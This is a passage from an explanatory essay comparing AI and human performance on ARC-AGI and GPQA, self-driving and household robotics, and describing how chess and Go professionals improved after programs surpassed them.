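Language models have surpassed human standards on some tests within a year. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the video games in ARC-AGI-3, test-takers see a few pairs of coloured grids. They have to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 members of the public, who averaged 60%. The best model in ARC Prize's May 2025 paper on the test scored 3.0%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026.

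That result is well above the average person's, but at least two people had solved each task in the set. It is also weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar puzzles than it seems. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that an earlier version of Deep Think had used the test's own colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers. Evidently, the model's training had included similar puzzles, which most of the human testers had not seen before. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared a month after the 84.6% result, no model reached 1%.

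The setup affects scores on ARC-AGI-2 as well as ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31%. When the company Poetiq wrapped it in software that made it check and revise its answers, the score rose to 54% and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. The higher score may be the relevant one for a customer who only wants the puzzle solved.

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has an unusually careful human baseline. Its designers gave each question to two groups. People with or studying for a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test appeared in November 2023.

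Many comparisons use only the "Diamond" questions, which the designers selected partly because their experts had answered them correctly, so those experts' scores are misleadingly high. OpenAI therefore recruited new experts, who scored 69.7%, and its model o1 scored about 78% in September 2024. In ten months, models had gone most of the way from the level of a clever outsider to that of a specialist. Each expert answered questions only in their own field, whereas o1 answered questions in all three, so the comparison if anything understates the breadth of the model's knowledge. However, it covers only multiple-choice questions with four options, which are a small part of a chemist's job.

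### Driving and housework

In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars to any team whose driverless vehicle could finish a desert course of about 230 kilometres. The best vehicle covered less than 12 kilometres. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009, and in 2020 Waymo started offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

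Within those areas, the cars may already be safer than human drivers. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from people driving in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, though the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million.

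Self-driving cars have not matched the range of places and conditions in which people can drive. A person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive a hire car in Oslo the next week, but Waymo maps and tests each new city before it opens there. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo suspended its service after many of its cars stopped in the street. Whether machines have overtaken people at driving depends on whether "driving" means a taxi ride across Phoenix or getting anywhere in any conditions.

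Household robots are further behind. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robot-control programs on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winner scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's home robot Neo in October 2025, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it remotely. Robots may have improved considerably since then.

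Games and exam questions have clear scores, and a program can fail at them millions of times using only electricity. A robot learning to handle plates breaks real ones, which have to be replaced. Slow progress so far does not imply that people will stay ahead for long. In 1990, Kasparov could still expect to score 98% against the best program on the Swedish rating list, and parity was only 15 years away. Housework has no rating scale like Elo's, so nobody can tell from today's failures how close robots are to parity.

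### How people changed

Chess players learned from the machines that overtook them. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared over 11.6 million moves by elite players with the recommendations of strong programs. The players' moves improved steadily between 1985 and 2021, with no distinct period of rapid gains except among the youngest top players in the late 1990s. The newest programs, based on neural networks, had not yet made a measurable difference to the best players.

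Young players also became grandmasters sooner. Bobby Fischer did so in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Strong programs, home computers and the internet all arrived in that period, so their effects are hard to separate. Human learning can speed up, but the table of ratings shows that it did not speed up enough to delay the overtake by more than a few years.

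More recently, researchers have tried to teach people ideas that only a machine had found. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for such ideas in AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also plays chess. After studying examples, four grandmasters solved more positions of the same kind than before. The sample is tiny, but the players were already among the best in the world.

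The change in Go was more abrupt. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player has lost three percentage points. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been in the past.

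Some of this is probably imitation. A move copied from a program counts as new the first time a person plays it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched such programs' choices far more often since 2017. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites Shin's work for the view that players' reasoning also improved.

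The timing partly supports that view. AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol were public from March 2016, but according to research that Bilalić and colleagues summarise, the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017. A strong program then became freely available, and players could test their own ideas on it. Quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained most. Players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly.
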